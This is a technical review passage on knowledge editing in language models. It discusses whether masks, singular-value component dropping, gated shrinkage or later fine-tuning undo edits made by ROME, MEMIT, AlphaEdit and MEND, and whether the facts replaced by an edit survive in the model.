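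Much of the amplification may be overfitting. With Gupta and colleagues' early stopping, the average probability that Llama3-8B gave to new facts added by AlphaEdit fell from 0.75 to 0.33, below the average for facts the model already knew. The edits also held up better than without early stopping.

### What the mask deletes

The mask mostly leaves in place the edit's large weight changes, which it should delete if it had isolated the part of the update that matters. In GPT-2 XL, the average norm of ROME's update was 18.47 over the whole matrix and 1.85 over the deleted positions. The deleted 10% of positions therefore held only about 1% of the squared update, compared with about 10% for a random selection of the same size.

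This suggests that the mask works largely by deleting original weights, and that it is a second edit that counteracts the first. Radiya-Dixit and Wang found earlier that deleting some of BERT's weights is enough to teach it a new task. Here the task would be to weaken whatever this layer adds too strongly at the subject, and the mask has 10 million entries to learn it with.

A simple test would be to restore the pre-edit values at the masked positions instead of setting them to zero. If the edits still disappeared, the mask would have found the changes the edits depend on. Holmov and colleagues ran this comparison for simpler rules but do not report it for the learned mask. For the rule that picks the largest edited weights, setting them to zero undid the edits far more effectively than restoring their original values.

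They also did not compare against random masks. Their baselines show that the choice of weights matters. Deleting the weights with the largest updates reversed over 90% of edits only after 30% of the layer was removed, and deleting whole columns required removing nearly everything. Deleting a random 10% would probably do little. But nobody has checked whether retraining the mask selects the same positions, and Bayazit and colleagues' masks for the same facts barely overlapped across seeds.

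Updates for different subjects should share some structure in any case. The update formula for a series of edits in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026), like ROME's own, multiplies every key by the same matrix $C^{-1}$. If the keys of different subjects share a component, their updates will too, whatever happens later in the network.

The best evidence that edits need the masked weights comes from applying the mask while ROME makes an edit, which lowered success from 98% to 38%. ROME's formula computes one update, designed to give the right output from the full matrix, so deleting a tenth of that matrix spoils the calculation. Holmov and colleagues infer that ROME cannot compensate for the blocked weights, but the formula includes no search for an alternative update. An editor that trained only the remaining 90% might succeed. Testing a random mask would also show how much of the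 60-point drop comes from deleting any tenth of the layer.

### A changed answer and a stored fact

The claim that old facts survive editing has independent support, and it does not depend on excess attention. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEdit to edit LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. The edits changed every answer tested, but when a Wikipedia summary of the old answer came before the question, the model returned to that answer in 72.53% of cases. The figure was 54.95% for ROME and 52.75% for MEMIT.

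These rates overstate how common the problem is, because Xie and colleagues built the dataset from cases where such prompts had worked. Mentioning an answer also makes a model more likely to repeat it, whether or not it remembers the fact. Xie and colleagues traced the old answer to particular attention heads in later layers, and found that MLPs tended to lower its probability. Holmov and colleagues agree that the old answer is still recoverable, but credit the MLPs with preserving it.

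One would expect the old fact to survive a localised update. ROME changes one matrix and leaves every other weight that supported the old answer unchanged. The new answer only has to outscore the old one, so a small change can alter what the model outputs without removing what it has stored. An L0 penalty could make the old fact more likely to survive, because it favours changing the fewest weights that will flip the answer, and erasing a fact stored in many places may require changing far more.

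### Related facts

An edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome should also change the answer to "Which country is the Eiffel Tower in?" *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced RippleEdits to test for such consequences, and found that prominent editing methods often fail to produce them. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), edited models do worst on two-step questions, and performance falls further with more steps.

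Holmov and colleagues attribute this failure to suppression, in which the edit blocks one answer and leaves the connected knowledge as it was. But completely overwriting one association could also leave the others untouched, if the model stores the tower's city and its country separately. The method that did best on RippleEdits was simple in-context editing, which states the new fact in the prompt and changes no weights. It leaves the old fact in place, so failing to overwrite that fact cannot be the whole reason other edits fail to spread.

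### Tracing and reversing edits from the weights

In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) undid edits without a mask, any training or knowledge of the edit. They split the edited matrix into rank-one components by singular value decomposition and dropped the strongest ones. In GPT-2 XL, ROME's update was nearly parallel to the strongest component, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, and dropping that component alone restored the original next word for 87% of edits.

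The table gives the best result for each setting, over all the numbers of components they tried:

| Editor | Model | Components dropped | Original next word restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 11 | 95% |
| ROME | LLaMA3-8B | 15 | 80% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 63% |
| MEMIT | Mistral-7B | 54 | 75% |
| MEND | GPT-2 XL and GPT-J | 1 | over 70% |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 475 | 81% |
| AlphaEdit | LLaMA3-8B | 2,162 | 64% |

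Someone without the original model would not know how many components to drop, so these figures are somewhat optimistic. Still, they offer a simpler explanation of why one procedure can undo so many edits. A ROME update tends to appear among the strongest components of the edited matrix, so dropping the top 10 to 15 undoes most edits, even though these components can vary between edits. Dropping only the strongest one is seldom enough outside GPT-2 XL. It restored the original word for 32% of edits in GPT-J and Qwen2.5-7B, and for 5% in LLaMA3-8B.

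They are also relevant to the editors that Holmov and colleagues did not test, AlphaEdit and hypernetworks such as MEND. MEND's edits are as concentrated as ROME's, but AlphaEdit's are spread over hundreds of components, so a mask that relies on one dominant signal might well fail on AlphaEdit.

Youssef and colleagues could also read the inserted answer from the weights. They fed a model a fixed, meaningless input, swapped in 600 edited matrices one at a time, and trained one of its layers so that the model would output the answer each matrix contained. Accuracy on new ROME edits was 91% to 99%, depending on the model, but it was below 3% with AlphaEdit.

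Other results suggest that edits are partly separable. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made 100 edits, then tried to undo 50 of them by training a soft gate for each entry of the strongest singular vectors, with no L0 penalty. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, the gates restored the original top word for 96% of the selected CounterFact facts and left the top word unchanged for 74% of the other edits. For AlphaEdit on LLaMA3-8B, the figures were 50% and 57%. Undoing half of the edits should have removed the rest too if all edits depended on exactly the same weights. But the gates were no clear improvement on editing the selected facts back with AlphaEdit. For ROME on GPT-2 XL, editing back preserved 85% of the other edits on CounterFact, compared with 74% for the gates, but 47% on zsRE, compared with 77% for the gates.

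### Edits that later training erases

Ordinary fine-tuning can remove edits by accident. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) tested 254 configurations, editing several models, fine-tuning them on unrelated question-answering data and then testing the edits again. Most configurations lost edits. In Llama2, the success rate of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits from zsRE fell from 93.23% to 50.45% after training with LoRA. But in some cases edits survived, and fully fine-tuning GPT-2 XL after 1,000 MEMIT edits raised their success rate from 77.85% to 81.22%.

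AlphaEdit's edits were generally more fragile than MEMIT's. With 100 zsRE edits to Llama2, LoRA fine-tuning lowered edit success by 35.37 points for AlphaEdit and 9.73 for MEMIT. Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit stores edits in directions that existing knowledge does not use, where fine-tuning can overwrite them without penalty. This explanation is not obvious, because plain gradient descent changes a matrix only along the keys in the training text, so it would barely change the matrix in directions those keys do not use.

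Fine-tuning may have weakened the edits without restoring the facts they replaced, so these losses may not be further evidence that the old facts remain in the model. On CounterFact, an edit fails when the old answer becomes more probable than the new one, and LoRA reduced the success of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama2 from 99.10% to 52.40%. That is close to the 50% expected by chance. If the old facts had fully returned, far more of the edits should have failed.

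Fine-tuning only the edited layers was enough to remove many edits. Fine-tuning only the other layers removed more edits than fine-tuning the whole model, even though it left the edited weights unchanged. An edit confined to a few layers can therefore still depend on the rest of the network.
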